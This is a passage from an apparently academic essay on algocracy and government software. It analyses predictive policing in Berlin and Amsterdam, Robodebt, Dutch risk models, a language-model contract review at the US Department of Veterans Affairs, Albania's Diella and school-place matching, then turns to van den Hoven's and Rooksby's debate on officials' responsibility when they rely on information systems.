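Lorenz and colleagues tried out their ideal type on KrimPro, a system the Berlin police developed to predict where burglars will break into homes. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a summary of a related study, explains how it works. KrimPro divides the city into 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 metres and estimates a risk score for each square every day. A square that reaches "high risk" keeps that status for three days. A central unit then sends colour-coded maps as PDF files to local police stations, where officers plan what to do.

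Some other German forces bought commercial software that relies mainly on the "near-repeat" theory, which holds that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a short time. Berlin's system also uses other indicators, according to *From Predictive Policing to Legal Tech* (2019), published by the German lawyers' association RAV. A Green party motion on the website Antragsgrün lists two of them, the average age of residents and the type of residential area, which can be a proxy for wealth. The motion also claims that nobody has proved the system helps fight crime, though a party motion is weak evidence for this. The research on KrimPro as an organisation examines instead how the maps affected police work.

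Lorenz and colleagues report that KrimPro shaped officers' professional assessments and centralised control over complex police work. Lorenz's thesis adds that the predictions standardised the work of officers who plan and decide on operations, and that the force encouraged these officers, through rewards and pressure from above, to use them.

The paper concludes that the case confirms the value of the type, but this support is weaker than it sounds. In the thesis, Lorenz first derived the features of an algocracy from the literature and then used the Berlin case to refine them, so the type should naturally fit Berlin fairly well. A stronger test would need a police force that wasn't used to build the type.

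KrimPro still did not fully match the pure type of algocracy. The pure type calls for more analytical skill, but local officers received no training in the system and saw it as a black box. They felt strong pressure to follow its maps, but people in the force disagreed about whether it made their work more effective, and working from probabilities was very different from ordinary patrolling. In a pure algocracy the system's advice would coordinate the staff, but in Berlin superiors had to push officers to follow it, so some of the control came from the old hierarchy.

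KrimPro's map was a PDF, so it could not physically stop officers from driving elsewhere. Officers who ignored it risked trouble with their superiors, which makes KrimPro look more like bureaucracy and surveillance than Aneesh's rule of code. But it clearly counts as algocracy by Danaher's definition, because software gathered and arranged the data officers used to plan their work.

In the related study *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (2021), Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared Berlin with Amsterdam, where the police used a similar program, the Crime Anticipation System. The researchers interviewed people at several levels of both forces and read policy documents. They sorted their findings by what each system allowed officers to do, how officers thought they ought to use it, and what officers believed about it.

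Amsterdam's system coloured high-risk areas on a map yellow, orange or red. Its forecasts reached officers on the street through intelligence specialists, who could choose which crimes to display and combined the forecasts with their own knowledge in weekly reports and daily briefings. The specialists' superiors wanted them to use the system but did not enforce this. Most interviewees found it helpful, though a minority of the specialists thought it added nothing.

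Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage" and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague". They attribute the difference to administrative culture, since each force used its software to reinforce its existing way of working. Meijer and Homburg had found much the same with telephone systems and e-mail. *The Organization in the Loop*, which also draws on German predictive policing, treats organisations as systems that both enable and restrict what algorithms do.

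The comparison weakens part of the ideal type that two of the same researchers had published a few months earlier. If automated advice can leave professionals room for judgment, then tighter central control is something an organisation may add, and the ideal type should not present it as a consequence of the software. It is unclear how far two cases can establish this. The researchers sensibly chose forces with comparable technology and different settings, but the programs weren't identical. A specialist who can change the map has more options than an officer who receives a PDF, and that difference comes from the software.

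The Amsterdam system also left room for judgment, but NL Times reports that the Dutch police have decided to end it. The country's Court of Audit had warned that police watched some areas more closely in the past, so forecasts from their records probably contain systematic biases. Specialists could depart from a forecast, but this did not correct the records behind it.

### Technocracy and algorithmic regulation

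Algocracy differs from technocracy, which is government by technical experts on the strength of their expertise, because it is defined by what structures the governing rather than by who governs. A committee of economists that sets interest rates from paper reports is technocratic without any software. If a parliament of farmers and teachers voted for the 20-hour rule and had a program apply it to every claim, the system would be algocratic, although no expert had chosen the rule.

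For the same reason, algocracy is compatible with both democracy and dictatorship, which are alternatives to each other. Either kind of state can run its tax office with the same program.

Danaher connects algocracy to epistocracy, rule by those who are thought to know best. The connection applies when people adopt software because they think it will make better-informed decisions. Following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, Danaher defines epistocracy broadly, as any case in which a society favours some group of decision-makers because of what they know, even if the group's advantage is temporary or covers only a few decisions. An agency that trusts a risk model over its caseworkers favours the model on similar grounds. Danaher later bases his argument about legitimacy on this parallel.

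Algorithmic regulation is closer to algocracy. The term usually refers to software that steers an activity towards a preset goal by continually collecting data about it and adjusting in response. A city might charge drivers more to enter the centre as traffic builds up, and lower the charge when the roads clear. This also fits Danaher's definition, because algorithms collect the data and affect what drivers do. The 20-hour program fits only Danaher's definition, because it applies the same threshold every day and never checks whether the people it refuses find work. Software that opens and closes the sluices of an unmanned canal has a goal and adjusts to feedback, but it would be hard to call it an algocracy because it doesn't organise decisions among people.

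Katzenbach and Ulbricht prefer the broader term "algorithmic governance" because it brings together fields that used to study surveillance, bias and transparency separately. They discuss predictive policing and the automated moderation of online content, and find that algorithmic governance varies from place to place. The broad term helps organise research, but does not by itself specify how the software affects an official.

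The idea of algocracy also draws on the work of the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that computer code regulates behaviour much as law or architecture does. Danaher says Lessig was mainly concerned with who owns and controls the code, while he himself is concerned with how code can make public decisions less transparent.

### Spreadsheets and traffic lights

Danaher's definition of algocracy comes close to including every office with a computer, and a definition that broad would be of little use. He does not specify the underlying technology, so a program cannot be excluded just because it is simple.

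An official who adds up ten incomes in a spreadsheet is using a computer-programmed algorithm to process data for a decision, but it hardly constrains her, since she chose the figures and could do the sum by hand. Her department might instead make everyone use one spreadsheet for all claims, with locked cells, a menu of five permitted reasons for refusal, and a formula that ranks claimants for investigation. The official then can't record a sixth reason, and she never looks at the claimants near the bottom of the ranking. This second spreadsheet meets every part of the definition, though it runs on the same software as the first.

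Traffic lights also fall on both sides of the definition. A light that changes every 40 seconds falls outside it, even if a computer chip does the timing, because the light doesn't collect or organise data. If sensors in the road count the waiting cars and a program decides which side goes first, the light seems to qualify, because it collects data, processes them and structures how drivers deal with one another. But it fails Aneesh's test, because it has no barrier to stop a driver from going through a red light and paying the fine.

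It is better to treat algocracy as a matter of degree, like bureaucracy. A village library has a few written rules and a tax authority has thousands, and nobody needs an exact number at which bureaucracy begins. Few people would call a junction an algocracy, but a definition that excluded it by requiring the software to inform people's decisions would also exclude the fully automatic benefits system, which Danaher plainly wants to include.

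How far software sets what an official can do depends on how much of what she knows about a case reaches her only through the software, and on what she would lose by acting against it. The official with ten incomes depends on the software for almost none of what she knows about a case, and would lose nothing by acting against it. For the Berlin officer, the map was one source among several, and ignoring it meant displeasing a superior. The official who must rely on an income figure from another agency's computer is the most constrained.

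## Real government systems tested against the two definitions

In 2015 Australia's welfare agency began using income figures from the tax office to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, harmed hundreds of thousands of people through a calculation simple enough to do by hand. This makes it a good first case for asking which real systems the words "infocracy" and "algocracy" describe, and whether a system has to be impossible to understand to cause harm.

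### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had yearly totals from employers. Officials had long used these totals to find people who seemed to have reported too little income, and then looked for payslips or asked the employer. Under Robodebt, the agency left that work to recipients, who received a notice asking them to explain the difference. If they did not, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

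Suppose a student earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 16, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her earnings for the year are 13,000 dollars, which the software averages to 500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 150 a fortnight, the software calculates that each of her 16 payments was 175 dollars too high, for a total debt of 2,800 dollars, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, but many people on benefits move in and out of work.

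Recipients could correct the result only by supplying evidence, sometimes payslips from years before. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exempt vulnerable people or give them more help, but it marked their files inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed. It also passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention all of the agency's enforcement powers.

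*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government later set up the inquiry, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The two counts may measure different things, since a person could receive a frightening notice and never owe a debt.

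Anyone who knew about the averaging could see the flaw in it, and many people did. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government continued it until November 2019. Meanwhile, tribunal members cancelled debts based on averaging, but their decisions settled only individual cases, so the agency could accept each one and keep averaging everyone else's income. The scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

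The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In the preface, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). The Commission described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and recommended in a sealed chapter that several people be referred for civil or criminal proceedings (JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023)).

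Robodebt was an algocracy in Danaher's sense because software matched the records, calculated the debts and structured how the agency dealt with recipients. It was hardly an infocracy, because it mostly replaced the officials who used to look for payslips, rather than directing their work. Like the Dutch speed cameras, it fits what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands

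From 2013, the Dutch tax administration checked childcare benefit applications using a risk model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each application based on its details. Officials still reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and could, at least formally, decide that nothing was wrong.

Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had a high score. Parents knew even less, since they often learned only that the authority wanted more documents or had stopped their payments.

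In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that it was unlawful and discriminatory for the model to use whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. It later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for this and other uses of nationality data. The authority had to examine the system itself to find the problem, because a parent could not have discovered it from her own letter.

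The model explains only part of the childcare benefits affair. It selected people for checks, but officials and courts interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not account for some of her costs might lose the whole benefit. A mother who received 12,000 euros and could not prove that she had paid 500 of her own might have to repay all 12,000. The tax administration also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents, without using a score, because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

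If the repayment rule had been milder, a discriminatory score would still have led to unfair checks on some families, but far fewer of them would have lost their homes or savings. Officials applying the harsh rule without a model would still have ruined families, though they would have selected them in some other way.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a separate Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and violations of labour law. Municipalities and national agencies could ask for a project in a particular area. SyRI then linked records on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The state did not tell residents that it had screened them. An investigator had to look into a report before anyone lost money.

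Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators because fraudsters might then adapt. It also denied that the system learned from data by itself. The judges said they could not check this claim because the state had not given them the necessary information.

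The judgment is about privacy and safeguards, so it doesn't include a count of people wrongly accused through SyRI. Both systems were algocracies by Danaher's definition. The benefits model also comes fairly close to the narrower type that Lorenz and colleagues describe, since its advice replaced officials' own sense of which applications looked suspicious. It was only partly an infocracy, because the score directed officials to certain files but the severity of the consequences depended on the law, superiors and judges.

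### Three obstacles to understanding a decision

In the SyRI case, the judges could not tell whether the system was a simple checklist that the state kept secret or a model too complex to explain, and a person who receives a decision from such a system cannot tell either.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle. The Dutch state withheld SyRI's indicators. Robodebt also involved secrecy, although its arithmetic was simple. The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the department responsible for social security law had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Recipients who disputed their debts did not know of this warning.

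A decision that involves many institutions can be hard to understand even when every document is public. In Australia, the tax office supplied the income figure, the welfare agency calculated the debt, another department was responsible for the law, and private firms collected some of the money. A recipient who called a debt collector reached someone who had no part in calculating the debt. The chain of Dutch systems that starts with employers' payroll software creates the same difficulty, even without any wrongdoing.

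The last obstacle is a model that people cannot interpret. Unlike secrecy, this obstacle and institutional complexity both count as opacity, because they can remain even when nobody conceals anything.

Robodebt shows that secrecy, scattered responsibility and an unlawful formula are enough to cause serious harm, even without an uninterpretable model. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) go further in *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on AI in Swedish public administration. They think most AI scandals so far happened because institutions were unprepared or failed in their democratic responsibilities, not really because of the technology.

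This is right about who was to blame in Australia, but it understates what the software did. Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Automation made it easier to apply a bad rule on a large scale, and at the scheme's height the system sent out about 20,000 notices in a week.

An uninterpretable model would have made Robodebt harder to challenge. Opponents could refute its calculations with one payslip and a calculator, but they still needed three years to stop it because ministers and senior officials did not want to listen. If a learned model had produced the debts, a recipient could still have shown that her own debt was wrong, but her lawyer would have found it much harder to show why thousands of others probably were too.

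### A language model that read contracts

The software in these cases worked on fields such as income or nationality, whereas a large language model works on text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing to predict which words come next, and people then use it to summarise, classify or answer questions. It can therefore do work that officials could never reduce to fields on a form.

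In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team under President Trump, had used such a model on contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. An engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that sent the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, with instructions on which services the VA should keep. The model returned the contract's estimated value and whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it.

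The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the program had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The model also had to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, but it had no information about their capabilities. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that nobody should simply run his code and follow the results.

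Officials at the department could reject the program's suggestions, and the department said its staff had reviewed the contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the program had marked and the department had cancelled. One was for a gene-sequencing machine used in research on cancer treatment. The overlap doesn't show that the program caused the cancellations, because reviewers might have chosen some of the same contracts without it. The evidence is also weaker than in Australia, since it comes from journalists and one engineer, and no court or official inquiry had tested it.

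Reporters could read the instructions and see that the program cut contracts off after the first few pages, but they could not read the steps by which the model got from a contract to a verdict. The model gave a short reason for each verdict, which can give a false impression of transparency because, unlike a risk score of 82, it looks like an explanation. The model produces the reason by predicting words, as it does all its text, so the reason may be plausible without describing what led to the verdict.

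Fixed programs can treat like cases alike, but Vinge and Fjaestad think this is hardly possible with generative AI, which produces text or images. A small change in the wording of a contract or of the instructions can change the answer. That is a strong reason for caution, although human reviewers are inconsistent too, and an agency could measure the problem by running the same contracts several times and counting how often the verdict changes.

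The contract program was an algocracy to the extent that reviewers worked from its list. It also resembles the type Lorenz and colleagues describe more than Robodebt does, because deciding whether a hospital needs a service is professional work. Better models would probably misread fewer prices, and a better program would send them the whole contract, but neither change would supply information about whether the department has a nurse who can do the contractor's job.

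### Albania's AI minister

Diella, a system used by the Albanian government, has the grandest title of the systems discussed here but may have decided the least. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use e-Albania, the government's online portal. AKSHI, the national information society agency, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister that would handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. In a recorded video shown to parliament, an avatar in traditional dress said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

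A month later, Diella was still an avatar that greeted the portal's users with simple answers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). It has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. After almost a year, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what part Diella played in tenders, where firms bid for public contracts. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of the procurement agency told the network the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished.

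There is no documented case of Diella awarding a contract or excluding a bidder. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj set a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into procurement, according to an undated notice from the state's Media and Information Agency. In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing, again by video (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)). Rama also announced a second system on that occasion, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. He promised that losing bidders could check every page by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

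Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to review two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet.

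In law, then, Albania has no AI minister. The court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over the grounds the opposition had chosen (ATV, *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*), so it did not rule that the arrangement was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)).

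The court added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds the power in law remains responsible for what she does through an AI system. The judges also want human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court's principle makes clear who is responsible, but it does not give an official any means of checking a recommendation she has to sign.

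People build and run Diella, which was supposed to remove corruption by removing people from decisions. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used the platform for fraud. The case still shows that when software evaluates bids, a dishonest official could try to rig a tender through the team that sets the criteria.

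For now, Diella is not an infocracy, nor is it an algocracy in procurement. As a chatbot on a portal, it affects how citizens find forms, but there is no evidence that it structures the procurement decisions for which Rama made it a minister.

### School places in New York and Gothenburg

Scandals are a poor sample of government software, because journalists and judges rarely investigate systems that work. New York City's method of assigning pupils to public high schools is a well-documented success. Around 90,000 pupils a year need a place. Until 2003, each could list up to five schools, which then made offers over several rounds. Some pupils held several offers while others waited. Some principals also hid places to fill later with pupils of their choice.

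The city replaced this with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each pupil ranks schools, and each school ranks its applicants by its own criteria. The program first sends every pupil's application to her first choice. A school with 100 places provisionally keeps its 100 highest-ranked applicants and rejects the rest, whose applications go to their next choices. If the next school ranks one of these pupils above someone it has kept, she takes that place, and the displaced pupil's application moves on. The offers become final only when there are no more applications to send.

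If a pupil doesn't get into a school she wanted, every place there went to someone the school ranked above her. Pupils can check this, and most people would call it fair. A pupil also gains nothing by tactically putting a less popular school first, as long as her list has room for every school she would accept.

In the year before the change, about 30,000 pupils ended up at a school they had not listed. In the first year of the new system about 3,000 did, according to Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, the economists who helped design it. The city also raised the number of schools a pupil could list from five to twelve, which may explain some of the improvement. The algorithm does not change how many good schools there are, or whether a school's criteria favour children from richer families.

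Gothenburg, in Sweden, used software for the same purpose in 2020, with much worse results. The program measured the distance from home to school in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city, so it assigned children to schools that were close on the map but a long journey away. Vinge and Fjaestad compare the affair to a cross between *The Trial* and *Catch-22*.

Both cities used rules that people could interpret, and both reduced the discretion of school staff. The New York designers had studied how pupils and principals behaved under the old system and chose a procedure with known properties. If Gothenburg had shown parents how it measured distance before it announced school placements, a parent with a map could have found the fault.

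### How the cases fit the definitions

| System | Infocracy? | Algocracy in Danaher's sense? | Main obstacles to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Hardly; it bypassed staff | Yes | Secrecy and institutional complexity |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Partly | Yes | Secrecy, institutional complexity and a learned model |
| SyRI | No | Yes | Secrecy, which also hid what kind of model it was |
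| Veterans Affairs contract program | No | Yes, where reviewers used its list | A model that nobody could interpret |
| Diella | No | Not yet in procurement | Institutional complexity |
| New York school match | Only in admissions | Yes | Few; the city can explain the procedure |

None of these systems is a clear infocracy, partly because they became known through scandals. Infocracy concerns the control of staff, and the news seldom covers things like a caseworker having to fill in a compulsory field. The Dutch student grants office of the early 1980s fits Zuurmond's term far better than any of these systems.

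"Algocracy" fits almost all of these systems, including the one that worked. This supports Danaher's decision to use the word neutrally, but the label alone cannot be used to predict harm. Vinge and Fjaestad use it as a criticism, writing that bureaucracy is subject to the law, whereas algocracy is shielded by its incomprehensibility. By their usage, the New York match would not be an algocracy, and it is unclear whether Robodebt would be, since people understood it well enough to prove it unlawful.

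### How many systems governments report

Governments have begun to count their AI systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies. The inventories listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with uses of generative AI rising from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting, and newer inventories will have made these totals out of date.

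In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5 per cent of these appeared in the public register of algorithms that the government had created after the scandals. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. A citizen who searched the register for the system that had scored her would probably have found nothing, and might have wrongly concluded that it did not exist.

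These counts are a poor guide to how much power software has. One entry may be a program that transcribes meetings, and another may affect a million benefit claims. The American inventories leave out national security systems, and their entries seldom give the number of people affected or the error rate. Many listed systems are pilots that may never affect a decision.

An inventory of AI also omits most of the software that Zuurmond, Bovens and Zouridis studied, because most official definitions of AI exclude compulsory fields, linked registers and fixed thresholds. Robodebt, which divided a sum of money by a number of fortnights, probably would not have counted as AI either.

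## Van den Hoven's argument that officials lose their autonomy

Jeroen van den Hoven's argument concerns the officials who work with government information systems, rather than people whose benefits are at stake, such as those harmed by Robodebt and the Dutch risk model. He made it in a 1998 handbook chapter, "Moral responsibility, public office and information technology", and Rooksby later reconstructed it step by step to criticise it.

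In one of Van den Hoven's cases, police in France shot and killed a driver after relying on a computer that wrongly listed the car as stolen. The officers caused the driver's death, but it is less clear how far they were morally responsible, because the error was not theirs. Philosophers traditionally discussed responsibility with simpler cases in mind, in which someone's action has a direct and well-defined result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

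### From dependence to lost responsibility

The argument is about "expert information systems", meaning computers that store, produce or retrieve information for people who make decisions. Some of them also recommend what to do. A police register of stolen cars counts, even if it is just a list of number plates. The argument has six steps:

1. An official who uses such a system is epistemically dependent on it. She has good reason to believe what it shows but cannot check it herself.
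2. She works in an epistemic niche, where she cannot inspect the system, it may be wrong, and she has to act quickly.
3. An official who is dependent on a system, and works in a niche of which it is part, is epistemically enslaved to it.
4. She therefore lacks intellectual autonomy, because she does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts.
5. Without intellectual autonomy she also lacks moral autonomy, because she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to others.
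6. So she is not morally responsible for a disaster that she causes by relying on the system.

The idea of epistemic dependence comes from the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 about people's reliance on experts. His principle is:

If A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe p, then A has good reason to believe p.

Most people who accept Einstein's theory of relativity could not test it, but they have good reason to think that physicists have good reasons for it. Under Hardwig's principle, that is enough to justify their belief. Van den Hoven, in *Knowledge and Democracy in Cyberspace*, points out that people who say smoking causes cancer cannot produce the medical evidence themselves. Scientists also depend on one another. Hundreds of researchers may sign a paper on particle physics even though none of them could evaluate a large part of the others' work.

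Dependence in this sense can be reasonable. If the register is usually right, an officer has good reason to believe that a car on it is stolen. But Hardwig's principle requires B to have reasons for a belief, which a person can have and a register cannot. Applying the principle to software means replacing B's reasons with the system's record of accuracy, or with the reasons of the people who entered the data. An official who knows neither has weaker grounds for belief than someone who trusts a physicist.

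An epistemic niche is a workplace that meets four conditions, including inscrutability and pressure. The system is inscrutable when nobody can see what all its computers are doing, or when there is too much for anyone to follow. The official is under pressure when they must decide, have very little time and cannot get expert help from outside.

The error condition is that the system may be wrong, for any of five reasons. Its designers may have misdescribed the task or the world. The system may be brittle, handling expected cases well but failing badly on others. It may contain bugs. Testing and proof cannot catch every fault. And systems can behave unpredictably when connected to one another.

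Van den Hoven calls the last condition opacity. It covers models that people cannot interpret, but also systems that they cannot test by questioning, as they usually test an expert. An officer can ask a colleague who reports a stolen car where he heard about it and how long ago. She can't question the register like this, even if it is a simple list. Van den Hoven derives opacity from the other three conditions, and Rooksby thinks that it adds nothing to them.

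Weggemans (2025), in *Computer says no*, uses parking enforcement to show that ordinary government work can turn into something like a niche. Parking officers once relied on their own eyes and memory. Meters and printed tickets then let them patrol larger areas. When drivers began to register their number plates digitally, officers no longer had a ticket to check behind the windscreen and had to use a handheld computer to see whether someone had paid. In cities with scan cars, which read number plates as they drive past, officers go only where the system sends them.

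A parking officer is under much less time pressure than the French police because nobody's life depends on how fast she decides. Weggemans emphasizes the scarcity of other information more than time pressure, which makes the idea of a niche more useful for government offices. A benefits caseworker has time to telephone one claimant, but she may have far too many files to telephone every claimant. Weggemans mentions prisons in Washington State where staff did a program's calculations by hand after a software error had led to the wrongful release of thousands of inmates. He doubts that such checks can last, because they take a lot of time and people make mistakes too.

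Van den Hoven's argument that officials in the niche lose their autonomy rests on the claim that people are not completely free to choose what to believe. An official's training also teaches her to accept the system's picture of the world as accurate. He concludes that when the screen lists a car as stolen, she is compelled to believe it, even though she does not know the grounds for that belief. Van den Hoven contrasts this with Kant's demand that everyone think for himself and John Stuart Mill's demand that "our understanding should be our own".

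An officer who acts on a belief she could not assess therefore lacks moral autonomy too, and van den Hoven holds that she is not responsible. He is more cautious in his own summary than in the six steps, describing a "threat" to users' standing as autonomous moral persons and saying that they "may" become dependent in this way. A year later, van den Hoven (1999) similarly concluded that using the Web may compromise scientists' capacity to take full moral responsibility.

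Officials had given up some of their moral autonomy long before computers. As Schmitz and Bryson (2025) note in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order exactly as if it agreed with his own convictions, and in exchange he bears little or no blame for complying. But a superior who gives an order has normally made a judgment that others can ask her to defend. When an official acts on a faulty database entry, nobody may ever have judged that this particular car was stolen.

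### Dependence outside the office

Rooksby objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to excuse people. If van den Hoven were right, she would be enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her own glasses. She lacks the skill to question the mechanic's judgment, and he may have made a mistake that she can't detect. Epistemic enslavement adds little more than time pressure to ordinary reliance on an expert, and nobody thinks that everyone who relies on an expert in a hurry stops being responsible for what they do.

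She also doubts that it matters much whether the expert is a machine. When an ordinary tool breaks and injures someone, its designer or builder may or may not be to blame, and people already know how to cope with that uncertainty.

This is a good objection to the word "enslavement" and to the assumption that dependence automatically makes officials blameless. It would be less effective against a milder version of the argument. Van den Hoven himself insists that deference is everywhere, including in science. In *Knowledge and Democracy in Cyberspace* he accepts that it may be justified locally, but he is uneasy about building political institutions on it. He asks how people can know who the experts are, whether those experts are morally trustworthy, and how deferring to them affects everyone else's self-respect.

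A caseworker's reliance on a risk model also differs from a driver's reliance on a mechanic. Rooksby can choose her mechanic and go to another one next time, but a caseworker did not choose the model and has no second one to consult. A mechanic's mistake usually harms the person who trusted him, whereas a caseworker's misplaced trust can leave a claimant unable to pay his rent. Even if dependence is common, it needs a better justification when officials exercise power over other people.

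### Accepting a claim without believing it

Rooksby then disputes the inference that officials lose their intellectual autonomy. Even if people cannot believe whatever they like, it does not follow that they must believe every reading on a screen. For example, she usually believes her car's petrol gauge, but she is not compelled to.

She uses a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Believing something means having a strong sense that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not one feels that it is true. For example, an air traffic controller's screen might show that a runway is clear when she can see a plane heading towards it. She believes that the runway is not clear, but she may accept that it is, because the system is generally much more reliable than she is and she has no time to investigate. If there is an accident,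 her defence is that it was rational to defer to the system, not that she was unable to do anything else.

This refutes the claim that officials are literally compelled to believe their computers. It applies less to the French officers than to the controller, who can look out of a window. A stolen car looks like any other car, so the officers probably had no evidence against the register and simply believed it.

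The controller's autonomy is also rather limited. Rooksby shows that the controller can still assess her grounds for relying on the system that produced the claim that the runway is clear. But van den Hoven's complaint that she does not know why the claim itself is true remains correct.

### What a misinformed official can still choose

Rooksby's best point is that the French officers kept their moral autonomy even if they could not help believing that the car was stolen. They still had to decide what to do about it, and the computer had given no instruction to shoot. Assuming they had less deadly options, they could have avoided killing the driver despite their mistake.

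Rooksby supports this with the philosopher Ronald Milo's account of when ignorance is an excuse. Ignorance excuses a person only if, given what she did not know, she could not have avoided the act, and if nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid the ignorance. The officers may meet the second requirement, but they do not meet the first. Rooksby concludes that they are answerable for the shooting, though perhaps not for their false belief. By "answerable" she means that others can ask them to account for their actions. Whether they also deserve blame is a separate question.

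Rooksby allows for exceptions. If a system gives an official an order, or leaves them with no reasonable alternative, they may have a real excuse. Her reply is therefore strongest for systems that only inform officials, such as a database of criminal records. Weggemans places these at one end of a scale that runs through systems that also advise to systems that make the initial decision.

Many government records are hard to place on this scale because an apparent fact already contains a decision. Unlike a record that a car is stolen, which leaves the response open, the status "ready for deportation" is more or less an instruction to officials. Weggemans describes the case of Aleksandr Dolmatov, a Russian activist who fled to the Netherlands in 2012 and applied for asylum. A mistaken entry in a computer system classified him and some 300 others as ready for deportation. The authorities put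 him in a detention centre, where he took his own life.

False information can also leave officers with fewer reasonable options, even when nobody gives them an order. If the French register had wrongly described the driver as armed and about to shoot, waiting might have looked reckless. The officers would still have had a choice in principle, but Rooksby's argument would be much weaker.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

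Rooksby leaves open when an official should trust her own judgment and when she should defer. An example with invented figures shows why this is hard. An official and a system each give a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases. The system is right in 95 per cent of them and the official in 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

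| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

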